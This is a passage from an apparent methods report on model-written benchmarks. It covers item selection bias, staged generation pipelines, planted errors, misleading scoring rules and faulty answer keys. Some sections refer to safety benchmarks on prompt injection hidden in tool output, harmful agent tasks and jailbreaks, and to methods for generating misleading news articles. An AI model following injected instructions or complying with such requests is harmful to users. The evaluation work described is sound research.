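| First model right | 196 | 84 |
| First model wrong | 84 | 36 |

If the engineer keeps only the 84 reviews that the first model got right and the second got wrong, the first scores 100 percent and the second scores 0. When both models answer those 84 reviews again, each still has a 70 percent chance of getting each one right, so both score about 70 percent and the gap shrinks to a few points of noise.

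A more reasonable rule, such as keeping only the reviews on which the models disagree, can also mislead. Suppose the models disagree on 168 of the 400 reviews, and by luck the first is right on 94 of these and the second on the other 74. The scores are 72.5 and 67.5 percent on all 400 reviews, a gap of 5 points, but 56 and 44 percent on the 168, a gap of 12 points. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.12 before the selection and 0.03 after it, although the selection added no evidence. McNemar's test gives about 0.14 both times, because it uses only the reviews on which the models disagree.

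The same thing happens if the engineer deletes the reviews that every model got right. Set A has 400 reviews and 48 mistakes. If no two models missed the same review, this deletes 352 reviews, and the models score 92, 83, 83, 75 and 67 percent on the remaining 48. The range grows from 3 points to 25, so a test that looked saturated now seems to discriminate well, even though the order of the models and the number of mistakes each one made are unchanged.

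*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which covers what teachers need to know about early reading, used such a rule to drop 237 of its 377 English questions, including 217 that all ten models on its panel answered correctly. The shorter test takes less compute to run, but a wider range of scores after the cut isn't evidence that the models differ more.

The exaggeration is worst when the real differences between models are small, as they are when an engineer is trying to rescue a saturated test. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulated a related problem, in which people report the score of whichever model ranks first. When two models truly differed by half a point, the winner's score was 1.23 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43 percent of the time. When they differed by 10 points, the expected exaggeration was less than 0.01 points.

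Selecting difficult items can even reduce the spread of models' scores. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 older language models in turn to filter easy items out of four tests. On one of these, MNLI, the models scored between 60 and 91 percent on the full test. After filtering with one of the strongest models, no model scored above 45 percent, and the scores were close together, not far above chance. The models' ranking also changed depending on which model was used to filter. Human annotators had disagreed about the answers to a disproportionate share of the remaining items, so the comparison relied more on doubtful labels.

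### Fresh answers and fresh items

One remedy is to choose items using one set of answers and report scores from another. This removes the effect of random slips, which was the only effect in the example with two equal models. But many mistakes aren't random. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models problems from a graduate economics exam, five times each. In its basic condition, only about one answer in six changed from one run to the next.

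If each model always gave the same answer to the same review, rerunning the 84 selected reviews would reproduce the 100-point gap exactly, even though the models are equally good on the full 400. To check whether the gap comes from the selection, the engineer needs to test the models on new reviews that weren't chosen based on the models' answers.

AutoBencher partly does this, because it writes the final questions after choosing the topic. Deniz and colleagues went further and repeated the process three times, generating new candidates for every service except privacy, which reused its templates. Rankings from different runs had an average Kendall correlation of 0.93 for safety and 0.74 for hallucination, so much of the ranking stayed the same when the items changed, especially for safety.

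In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) handle a similar problem in choosing prompts. They repeatedly split the test items, using one part to choose a prompt and the other to score the chosen prompt. Splitting the items is harder when the items themselves are being chosen, but the engineer can split the models instead.

### Models held out of the selection

A held-out model's answers play no part in choosing the items, so its score can't be too high or too low merely because someone selected items it happened to get right or wrong. SSP-Bench tested held-out models, using a separate panel from the one that chose the items, but AutoBencher ranked the same 17 models that determined the winning topic. On Fordism, a system of mass production, Gemini Pro ranked 16th, compared with an average rank of 6 on the human-written economics tests. AutoBencher's novelty measure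 favors topics that change the rankings in this way, so new questions can confirm that Gemini Pro is weak on Fordism but not that it is weak on economics.

Held-out models can also show that a selection doesn't carry over, since items chosen because one model fails them may pose little difficulty for a stronger one. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tried to remove legal multiple-choice questions that a model could answer from the options alone. It filtered them until Claude Haiku 4.5, shown only the options, got 20.4 percent of the remaining questions right. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5 percent right under the same conditions.

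Holding out individual models may not be enough to prevent bias if related models still help choose the items. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar and translation benchmark, used models from five developers to choose its items, then rescored each developer's models on items chosen without that developer's models. Scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's, compared with sampling noise of 0.03 to 0.04 per model. Scores for OpenAI's and Google's models hardly changed. SSP-Bench used models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to choose its items and then tested newer models from all three, so some bias against the newer models is possible.

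*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared three outside models with models from the families that had filtered its questions. The two groups may differ in ability, so this check is weaker than the one in *M-GATE*, which compares each model with itself.

### Results before and after

Reporting scores on both the selected items and a random sample of the candidates shows how much of the spread came from selection. The table shows which remedies the four main studies used.

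| | New items or runs | Held-out models | Comparison with unselected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher | New questions on the chosen topic | No | Only with human-written tests |
| SSP-Bench | Three runs of the whole process | Yes | Random subsets of the candidates |
| ActuBench | None reported | No | None reported |
| Specification stress test | None reported | No | Random scenarios |

The missing checks matter less for ActuBench because 50 models contributed to the average, so no single model had much influence on which questions stayed. In the stress test, the random scenarios show that disagreement is associated with breaches of the specification, but they don't show how many of the disagreements would recur if the models responded again.

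An outside standard can show whether selecting items makes the ranking more accurate as well as spreading out the scores. Zhou and colleagues picked small sets of items by their statistical information and compared the resulting rankings with those from arenas, where people vote for the better of two responses. The rankings from selected items matched the arenas more closely than rankings from random subsets of similar size or from all the items. Human preference is only one standard, but selection can't produce agreement with it just by widening the gaps between scores.

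Selection also needs a large supply of candidate items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared 15 filtering rules. One rule kept only items with an average success rate between 40 and 60 percent, which left 30 to 64 items in three of the paper's pools, too few to estimate difficulty usefully.

The shop's engineer could generate 2,000 reviews and have a panel of other models choose 400 of them. Ideally, the panel models would come from different developers and be about as strong as the shop's five candidates. The engineer should check the 400 chosen reviews for wrong labels, then test the five candidates on them and on another 400 drawn at random from the 2,000. If the chosen reviews separate the candidates much better than the random ones do, the engineer can repeat the process with a new batch to see whether the same models score highest.

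## How else can test items be made?

Keeping 400 of 2,000 generated reviews discards four-fifths of them, and it helps only if some of the 2,000 are hard. The engineer could instead change how the generator writes reviews. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, but few compared their method with direct prompting, and those that did mostly measured item quality rather than how well the items separate models.

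### Writing in stages

Yuan and colleagues made the closest comparison when they built BenchMaker. GPT-4o mini wrote questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, once through plain requests and once through the full BenchMaker system, and 21 models answered them. They used existing human-written tests as the standard. The table shows the results for mathematics, where the standard was MATH.

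| | Direct prompting | BenchMaker | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the answer key (human test = 1) | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Variety of vocabulary (entropy) | 7.1 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| Correlation between labelled and actual difficulty | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Error rate on the hardest items | 57% | 65% | 65% |
| Correlation of models' scores with those on the human test | 0.65 | 0.93 | |
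| Cost per item | 0.2 cents | 0.5 cents | |

Direct prompting produced repetitive wording and many wrong answers, and it gave little control over difficulty. It performed worst in mathematics. In the other two subjects, its scores already correlated with the human tests at 0.87 and 0.84, and BenchMaker raised the correlations to 0.97 and 0.95.

BenchMaker makes each question as follows.

1. The generator draws up a pool of attributes for questions and a pool of strategies for making them harder, such as requiring more steps of reasoning.
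2. It receives a random set of attributes, one strategy and the hardest questions so far, and writes five candidates. It checks its work at every step and starts again if it finds an error.
3. The program keeps the candidate whose vocabulary differs most from that of the earlier questions.
4. The generator answers the question several times without seeing the recorded answer. The share of attempts that disagree with that answer becomes the difficulty label.
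5. If the most common attempt differs from the recorded answer, the generator compares the reasoning behind the two and picks one.

The fourth step estimates difficulty with little compute. On the general-knowledge questions, the difficulty that the researchers requested had almost no correlation (0.04) with how often the 21 models failed. The correlation was only 0.09 when the generator rated the finished questions, but 0.42 when it took its own test.

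Yuan and colleagues also added the remedies one at a time on the mathematics questions. The two remedies for wrong answers raised the correctness of the answer key from 0.66 to 0.99, and the error rate on the hardest questions fell from 55 to 43 percent. Some of the apparent difficulty therefore came from wrong answer keys. Feeding the hardest questions back to the generator and giving it harder strategies then raised the error rate to 65 percent, but correctness fell to 0.92, so wrong keys may explain part of that rise too. When the researchers read 80 of BenchMaker's questions, they found three with wrong answers and three that were confusing.

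None of the ten criteria measures the spread of scores across models. The one that sounds closest is behaviour diversity, the share of models that get one of two randomly chosen questions right and the other wrong. Directly prompted mathematics questions scored 0.37 on it, the human test 0.36 and BenchMaker 0.41. But if half of the questions had wrong answer keys and every model got only the other half right, behaviour diversity would be about 0.5, its highest possible value, even though every model would have the same score.

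If every model scored 98 percent, behaviour diversity would be about 0.04. It was much higher on the directly prompted questions, so the models did not all score near 100 percent. But if about three in ten answer keys were wrong, even a perfect model would score only about 70 percent, and the models' scores may have clustered below that maximum.

Correlation with human-written tests doesn't show how well a test separates models either. If three models score 96, 97 and 98 percent on one test and 40, 60 and 80 percent on another, their scores are perfectly correlated, even though the second test separates them much more widely.

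BenchMaker's extra steps add only about 0.3 cents per item. A stronger generator wasn't clearly worth the money. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o raised the price of a mathematics question from 0.5 to 8.2 cents, but the correlation with MATH stayed at 0.93.

### Building on existing data

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer pipeline, BenchHarness, which makes new items from labelled images, recordings and texts. After a user describes an ability to test, one group of model-driven agents divides it into subtasks and finds suitable datasets. A second group takes each sample, proposes two or three ways to use it, then plans and writes an item. This group reviews the item twice and has one chance to repair it between reviews. For example, the system used a photograph labelled as a German Shepherd to write a question about how to divide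 a herding job between the dog and its handlers.

BenchHarness can also use test results. A model takes the finished test, then an agent studies the questions the model got wrong and writes advice for the next version. Fourteen of the 16 tests in the study went through one or two such rounds.

The researchers compared BenchHarness with a baseline they call Direct Generation, using four generators on three of the tests. In the baseline, a single model with tools searches for data, then drafts, checks and revises each item, so it isn't direct prompting as defined here. Two judging models scored the items out of 100. The average score for testing the requested ability was 92.1 with BenchHarness and 78.2 with the baseline, and the score for valid answers was 95.8 and 91.2 respectively. GPT-6.1 Sol was both a judge and one of the generators, so its scores may favour its own items. The comparison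 covers judged quality and doesn't show which method separates models better.

Xiong and colleagues compared the gaps between models on the new items with the gaps on the original datasets. On six tests, models scored between 80 and 100 percent on the original tasks and 5.8 to 72.7 points lower on the new items. The gaps between pairs of models grew by 2.9 to 27.3 points. This shows that a new question about familiar material can restore the spread in scores, but not that a plain request for such a question would have failed to do so.

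Even this pipeline produced tests that strong models nearly mastered. On the 200 geography items, 16 models scored between 44.5 and 98.5 percent, but the top three were within half a point, or one item, of each other. GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote the items, scored between 91.5 and 98.5 percent on all seven tests that combine images and text. Gemini 3.8 Flash tied with it on geography, so writing the items can't be the only reason for the high scores.

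An item goes through at least five model calls, so it should cost several times as much as an item written in a single request. But the stages reduce waste. On average, 76.7 percent of the items that BenchHarness submitted passed the final review. When the researchers replaced the staged writing with a simpler agent, the share fell to 18.8 percent, so that agent would need about four times as many attempts to fill a test.

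### Making solved problems harder

Unlike most test items, programming problems have answers that a computer can produce by running a solution. *BenchEvolver* (2026) uses this to turn problems that models already solve into harder ones. Its main source is LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems.

1. The generator starts from a working solution to an existing problem and changes it so that the original method is no longer enough.
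2. It writes a new problem statement and test inputs to fit the changed solution, then runs the solution to get the correct outputs.
3. A model that sees only the statement writes a slow but simple program for the same problem, and a model also predicts the example outputs from the statement. If the results disagree, the system has three attempts to repair the problem.
4. A small target panel of models tries the problem, with four attempts each. The system keeps the problem only if it is clearly harder for them than the original.
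5. The system records what worked and what failed, and uses this in its next attempt. It makes up to ten attempts per original problem.

The table summarises results for eight models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The figures are percentages of attempts that passed every test, or differences between those percentages.

| | Medium, original | Medium, evolved | Hard, original | Hard, evolved |
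|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 96.5 | 69.6 | 87.0 | 45.7 |
| Range | 12.0 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 40.6 |
| Mean pairwise difference | 4.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 18.0 |
| Range of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 12.6 |

The spread roughly doubled overall and grew about fivefold among the three strong models in the last row. Some of the drop in scores must come from selection, since the system started from problems that the target panel could solve and kept only problems on which the panel did worse. But selection explains little of the drop on the hard problems, where the two models on the panel, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell by 42 points on average and the other six fell by 41.

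The order of the models also changed. Qwen 3.7 Max ranked last on the original hard problems, with 74.4 percent, and second on the evolved ones, with 58.6 percent. There were only 55 evolved hard problems, and some came from the same original, so the order of models next to each other in the ranking is uncertain.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the evolved hard problems but solved them in only 56.8 percent of its attempts, so a generator can write problems it often fails. Six expert programmers reviewed a larger pool of problems without knowing which were original. They rated the evolved problems harder than the originals (3.2 against 1.8 on a five-point scale) and slightly clearer (4.8 against 4.5), so confusing wording doesn't explain the lower scores.

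The study's closest comparison with ordinary prompting is a version of the system that writes the problem before the solution. With GPT-5.4 mini as the generator, this version produced an acceptable harder problem for 29 of 65 originals, while the full system did so for 45. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 79 percent of this version's problems to be valid, compared with 98 percent of the full system's. The comparison covers only yield and validity, so it doesn't show whether starting from the solution also produces problems that separate models better.

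The researchers combined 64 evolved problems with 27 difficult originals into LiveCodeBench-Plus, on which the eight models score between 27.5 and 62.6 percent. They kept only problems with an overall success rate between 5 and 75 percent across the same eight models. Some of the 35-point range may therefore be an artifact of this selection, as with other tests whose items were selected using the tested models' results.

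Every accepted problem takes many model calls, including four attempts by each model on the target panel. The method also needs answers that a program can compute, which rules out most, but not all, claims in product reviews. For example, a buyer might write that a full 1.7-litre kettle fills eight 250-millilitre mugs, and a program can confirm that it fills fewer than seven. The engineer could then make the error harder to catch by putting the two volumes in different parts of a long review.

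### Planting errors to a specification

When a prompt only asks for an error, the generator determines its type and how obvious it is. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, specified both in advance. They planted 357 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general issues such as consistency, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100.

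A model proposed each edit from a detailed description of the error, and a program rejected edits that broke the rules. Every paper had three altered copies, each containing up to four errors, plus a clean copy for measuring false alarms. FLAWS (2025) also planted errors in machine-learning papers. The researchers note that it and other earlier benchmarks of this kind didn't grade the severity of errors, and most didn't use clean copies.

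They tested twelve reviewing systems, including three models that each reviewed papers with two prompts. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report. The long one had 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each model reported.

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
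|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |
| Range | 48.6 | 24.0 | 52.8 | 30.0 |

The test with these planted errors was far from saturated. The best result among the twelve systems was 81.1 percent, and the strongest systems caught between 57 and 73 percent of the subtle errors. By contrast, GPT-5.4 rejected 99 percent of the research proposals with swapped datasets in SoundnessBench. The audit's task is harder because the errors are often smaller, the documents are full papers, and the short prompt doesn't mention errors.

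The range fell by almost half with the long prompt, although the errors were the same. A model that gets a one-line request for a referee report can notice a wrong decimal and not mention it, so the wider range under the one-line prompt partly reflects differences in thoroughness. An engineer who compares two ways of making items should therefore give the tested models identical instructions, because a change in the prompt could easily have a larger effect than a change in the items.

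Detection generally rose with severity, and the systems ranked in nearly the same order at every level. However, the severity labels are comparable only within one type of error. For general issues, a subtle error can be a typo, which a reviewer may notice but consider too minor to report.

The results for citation errors give some support to the idea that flaws are easy to catch when models share the relevant knowledge. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 58 percent of the citation errors in machine learning and 18 percent of those in astrophysics. The researchers judged that general knowledge of the field was enough to catch 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. They also suspect that the models know the machine-learning literature better. However, different models planted the errors in the two fields, which could explain some of the difference.

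Zubeldia and colleagues report false positives as the percentage of a system's complaints about the clean papers in which the complaint was clearly wrong. This was below 10 percent for most systems. The measure differs from the false-alarm rate used for the shop's reviews, because a system that makes many valid complaints about a paper can also make a false one. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the leading systems, 30 percent of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

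Grading takes most of the work in such a test. Planting an error takes one accepted edit, but a panel of three models had to decide whether each review mentioned each error, which came to 4,084 decisions. People checked these decisions for only one paper. The audit didn't include errors that a model planted on a plain request, so it can't show how much the specification contributed. It also didn't compare planted errors with natural ones.

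### Does the method change the spread?

The best test would keep the subject and the generators fixed and vary only the method of writing. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Seven models wrote misleading news articles on 60 fixed topics, using direct prompting and six other published methods. They wrote some articles from scratch and made others by distorting real ones, for a planned total of 5,880.

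GPT-5.2 rated each article on how many specific claims it made, how much harm it could do, how credible its sources looked, how closely it resembled real journalism and how much effort it would take to verify. These ratings measure the burden an article would place on fact-checkers, not whether a model would recognise it as false.

The table gives the results for articles written from scratch, on a scale from 0 to 100. The costs are averages over both kinds of article.

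| Method | Average of the five ratings | Effort to verify | Cost per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 57.6 | 54.9 | 0.8 cents |
| DisinfoCap | 60.8 | 50.2 | 0.9 cents |
| JailNewsBench | 64.3 | 68.8 | 1.0 cents |
| MisinfoQA | 68.0 | 48.1 | 1.1 cents |
| ISC | 69.7 | 55.4 | 2.8 cents |
| PoisonedRAG | 71.3 | 52.3 | 1.2 cents |
| PAP | 76.0 | 79.2 | 1.3 cents |

Directly prompted articles had the lowest average, but articles from three of the other methods looked easier to verify. The directly prompted articles scored lower mostly because they made fewer specific claims, showed weaker signs of credibility and had a less convincing style. The study's overall score, 7.7 for direct prompting and 69.0 for ISC, also counts refusals and badly formatted replies, which were much more common with direct prompts. The table leaves those out, so the methods' averages may cover different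 mixes of models and topics.

The main comparison of methods doesn't show the spread between models because it averages over all seven. Huang and colleagues also ranked every combination of model and method, and the highest-scoring model paired with the strongest method didn't consistently rank at the top, so the order of the models may depend on the method. But these rankings compare models as writers. The engineer needs to know how well different models detect what one generator wrote, and only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fact-checked the articles.

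Writing an article cost 1.4 cents on average, and fact-checking it cost 17.9 cents, mostly for web searches. At those rates, 400 articles would cost about $6 to write and $71 to check. A generator that records the flaws it plants saves some of the checking, but the engineer still has to confirm that the rest of each item is true.

None of these five studies compared the spread of a panel of models' scores on directly prompted items with the spread on items made another way from the same material. The shop's engineer could make that comparison by having the same generator write 400 reviews from a plain request and 400 in stages, covering the same products and with the same numbers of flawed and sound reviews. After correcting the labels in both sets, the engineer would give them to the same five models with identical instructions and compare the mean pairwise differences in detection rates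 and in false-alarm rates. At BenchMaker's prices, writing all 800 reviews would cost less than $3.

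## When does a wide spread mislead?

Suppose the scores of the shop's five models span 30 points on the reviews written in stages and 3 points on the reviews from a plain request. Only the first set has much chance of ranking the models, but the engineer still doesn't know whether the top-scoring model is the best at spotting false claims. One very weak model can widen the range, and so can selecting items based on the models' answers. Even a statistically significant spread that recurs on every rerun can come from the scoring rule, differences in some other ability, the generator or a faulty answer key.

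### Scoring rules

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads a record of what an agent did and says whether it was unsafe. The main score is F1, which can favour models that flag nearly everything, as the study of clinical notes showed.

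R-Judge has 571 records, of which 301 (52.7 percent) are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have a detection rate of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 would be

2 × (0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below that, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The score for always flagging also rises with the share of flawed items. If 90 percent of a shop's test reviews were flawed, always flagging would score 0.947.

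The table compares this program with three of the models. The detection rates and the F1 scores marked "about" are derived from the audit's other figures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe records a model catches and the share of safe records it clears.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.690 |
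| Llama 3.1 8B | about 100% | 96% | 0.52 | about 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | about 39% | 21% | 0.59 | about 0.49 |
| o3-mini | about 55% | 3% | 0.76 | 0.702 |

Llama 3.1 8B flags nearly everything, yet its F1 is about 20 points higher than GPT-4.1 nano's and ties with o3-mini's. Despite the wide gap, F1 ranks Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano in the wrong order. F1 doesn't mislead for every model. DeepSeek-V3 has the highest balanced accuracy of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, at 0.85, and its F1 is about the same.

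How unusable answers are scored can matter just as much. InjecAgent, another of the four benchmarks, tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output. Among usable answers, Llama 3.1 8B resisted 32 percent of attacks and Amazon's Nova Pro resisted 60 percent. But Llama gave usable answers on only 116 of 300 items, while Nova Pro gave 275. If unusable answers count as resisting the attack, Llama leads by 74 percent to 64 percent.

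### Measuring something else

A benchmark can also spread models out by an ability other than the one it is named for. Wang, Han and colleagues checked whether the safety scores mostly follow general knowledge, which they measured with MMLU and the science test GPQA Diamond.

Across 20 models on R-Judge, MMLU scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with F1 and 0.71 with balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records a model labeled safe. Some correlation is expected, because a model has to understand a record to see the danger in it. Still, choosing the model with the best F1 partly selects for general knowledge.

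AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks. After an adjustment for general knowledge, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with safety on a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. That estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.97. General knowledge alone had a correlation of only 0.08 with the jailbreak test. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the result supports AgentHarm as a measure of compliance but not of safety in general.

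A weakness of AgentHarm is that it counts an agent as safe if it attempts a harmful task and fails. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of 18 models, 0.89, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.78. The 8B model may have scored higher partly because it was less able to complete the tasks. But inability can't explain the whole ranking, because models that refused more often also tended to have higher safety scores (a correlation of 0.69).

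When the researchers split each of these three benchmarks into random halves, the models' scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.96, after the usual correction for halving a test, so a shortage of items doesn't explain the results above. But the rankings differed between benchmarks. With R-Judge scored by the share of safe records a model cleared, the rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so they can all be valid, but a developer's choice of benchmark would affect which models appear safest.

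### Favouring the generator's family

A generator might write questions that suit models related to it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) separates this from grading bias, where a model gives its own answers higher marks than they deserve. Comparing a model's score on its own test with its score on a test from another source isn't enough to show either bias, because the tests may differ in difficulty. *Silencer* (2025) also found that some models tend to score too low on model-written benchmarks. A fair comparison also needs unrelated models.

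Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *IndustrialKnowEval*. Their benchmark has 43,282 questions about industries such as metallurgy and electric power. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus wrote all of them, and six of the 18 models tested also belong to the Qwen family. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 new questions from 100 of the source texts, using the same instructions. Twelve models then answered both versions.

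The two Qwen models among the twelve scored 2.2 points lower on Qwen-Plus's questions than on Claude's, while the other ten scored 0.5 points higher. Qwen-Plus's questions therefore gave the Qwen models no detectable advantage. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 6.4 points against the Qwen models to 1.1 points in their favour, so any advantage is probably small. However, the panel included no Claude model, so the comparison can't show whether Claude's questions favour Claude models.

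The two versions also ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.79. GPT-6 Sol came first and Llama 3.1 8B last on both, and the range was 37 points each time. But much of that agreement comes from the models at the extremes. Without GPT-6 Sol and the two Llama models, the correlation falls to about 0.49. The remaining nine models scored within 9 points of one another on each version, so sampling noise on 300 questions could explain most of the differences in their order. A buyer choosing among these nine shouldn't rely on either ranking.

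Grading had a larger effect. When Qwen-Plus graded answers to open-ended questions, GPT-5 scored 84 percent and GPT-6 Sol scored 76 percent. When GPT-6 Sol graded the same answers, its own marks rose by an average of 20 points relative to those of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. This looks like self-preference, but GPT-6 Sol also agreed best with three human experts on a sample of 50 answers (a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.76 for Qwen-Plus). We can't tell from this evidence which judge was wrong about the top two models. The shop would have the same problem if it asked its models to explain the false claim in a review and used another model to mark the explanations.

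### Wrong answer keys

Suppose 20 of the 400 reviews have the wrong label. A model that makes no mistakes will disagree with all 20 labels and score 95 percent. Another model makes the same error as the generator on 15 of the 20 and makes no other mistakes. It is right about 385 reviews, but it matches the key on 395 and scores 98.75 percent, so the worse model leads by 3.75 points. The two models disagree on 15 reviews, and the worse one matches the key every time, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.00006 and rerunning it would only confirm the false lead.

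Wrong labels do less harm when they are unrelated to the models' answers. If a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong, a model that is truly right with probability a will match the key with probability

e + (1 − 2e) × a

With 5 percent of labels wrong, true accuracies of 100 and 90 percent become scores of 95 and 86. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, but the order stays the same apart from sampling noise. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) simulated this by flipping labels at random 1,000 times under several error rates. The new rankings had average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 with the original. As the paper notes, this doesn't rule out systematic bias.

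Land and Bikel found what looks like a systematic case among six reward models, which are trained to score other models' responses. Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with 78 percent of the answer keys that Land and Bikel had flagged as wrong, while the other five agreed with 38 percent. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. If 5 percent of a benchmark's keys were wrong, this 40-point gap in agreement would raise its score by 2 points relative to the others.

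Zheng reports that at least one of two human raters found a fatal flaw in 3.4 percent of 146 model-written items from BenchBench. If every one of those flaws were a wrong key, the same difference in agreement would be worth 1.4 points, enough to change the order on a saturated test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes such a test, which involves choosing the right meaning of a word. The leading systems are within a point of one another, and a few percent of the labels are wrong.

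A grader's mistakes can also change a ranking, as in the study of Indian financial regulation. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six physics benchmarks. In one PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). The grading program gave no credit, although this equals the answer in the key, √6P/18. The researchers corrected the grading, then repaired or removed faulty questions. The table shows the difference, in points, between the highest and lowest scores among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

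| Benchmark | Range before | Range after | Leader before | Leader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 20.0 | 2.6 | Gemini | GPT |
| UGPhysics | 8.3 | 4.3 | Gemini | GPT |
| PRISM-Physics | 5.5 | 9.8 | GPT | GPT |
| HLE-Physics | 6.3 | 13.8 | GPT | GPT |
| CMT-Benchmark | 10.5 | 9.2 | GPT | GPT |
| CritPt | 14.6 | 32.9 | GPT | GPT |

Correcting errors in the answer key or the grading removed nearly all of a 20-point spread on PHYBench and moved GPT-5.6 Sol from last place to first. On three other benchmarks, corrections widened the range, so such errors can also hide differences between models.

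The corrected order may also mislead. On the first four benchmarks in the table, the physicists read only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, so removing the faulty ones would tend to help GPT more than its rivals. Those removals can't explain most of the change on PHYBench, where the physicists removed only 13 of 100 questions and GPT's score rose from 26.5 to 90.2 percent. On the last three benchmarks, GPT and Claude could use tools and Gemini could not, which probably accounts for part of the remaining range.

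Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter less for the ranking of a large and varied panel of models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored 103 image-recognition models, accepting corrected labels alongside the originals. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.5 to 70.5 percent, but the old and new rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.90 on the paper's sample.

Trying to make a test harder can introduce new faults. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model-written wrong options added in MMLU-Pro lowered models' scores, but that some of these options were implausible and some questions ended up with more than one right answer.

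### Checking the ranking

The engineer can guard against a misleading scoring rule by reporting false-alarm rates beside detection rates and by adding two imaginary models to the results, one that flags every review and one that flags none. If a real model's headline score is close to either of theirs, the engineer should check its detection and false-alarm rates before ranking it.

Agreement with an independent ranking helps to show that a set measures the right ability. For the shop, that could be a ranking on real reviews. The two tests shouldn't share a generator, a grader or an answer key, because a shared error could make them agree. Five models are too few for this check, since two random orders of five models have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. In the agent-safety audit, a correlation of −0.64 across an early panel of seven models suggested a strong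 trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, but it disappeared when the panel grew to 18.

Adding a second generator can reveal whether the benchmark favours models from the same family as its generator, provided the panel includes models from both generators' families as well as unrelated models. The engineer would give both generators the same products and instructions, then check whether each family does unusually well on reviews written by its own generator.

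Experts need to read some of the items to find wrong labels. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, selected 20 questions that all 21 of its models got right and the 20 that the fewest got right. The questions that few models get right may have wrong labels. To check a ranking, an expert should start with the items that separate the leading models. If two models score 98 and 96 percent on 400 reviews, their answers differ on at most 24 of them.

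The expert should judge each review without seeing its label or the models' answers. Besides some reviews chosen at random, the sample should include reviews that either model missed, so that the corrections don't favour one of them. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that statistics on models' answers can overlook faults such as cultural ambiguity. After the corrections, the engineer can rescore the saved answers without running the models again.

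### Combining the checks in one score

Qian and colleagues tried to build two such checks into a single rating in Benchmark². Besides the discriminability score, they use two other criteria.

- Ranking consistency is the average Kendall correlation between a benchmark's ranking of the models and the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field.
- Capability alignment looks for inversions, in which a larger model fails an item that a smaller model from the same family gets right. The score is e^(−12r), where r is the share of comparisons that are inversions. If 5 percent are, the score is 0.55.

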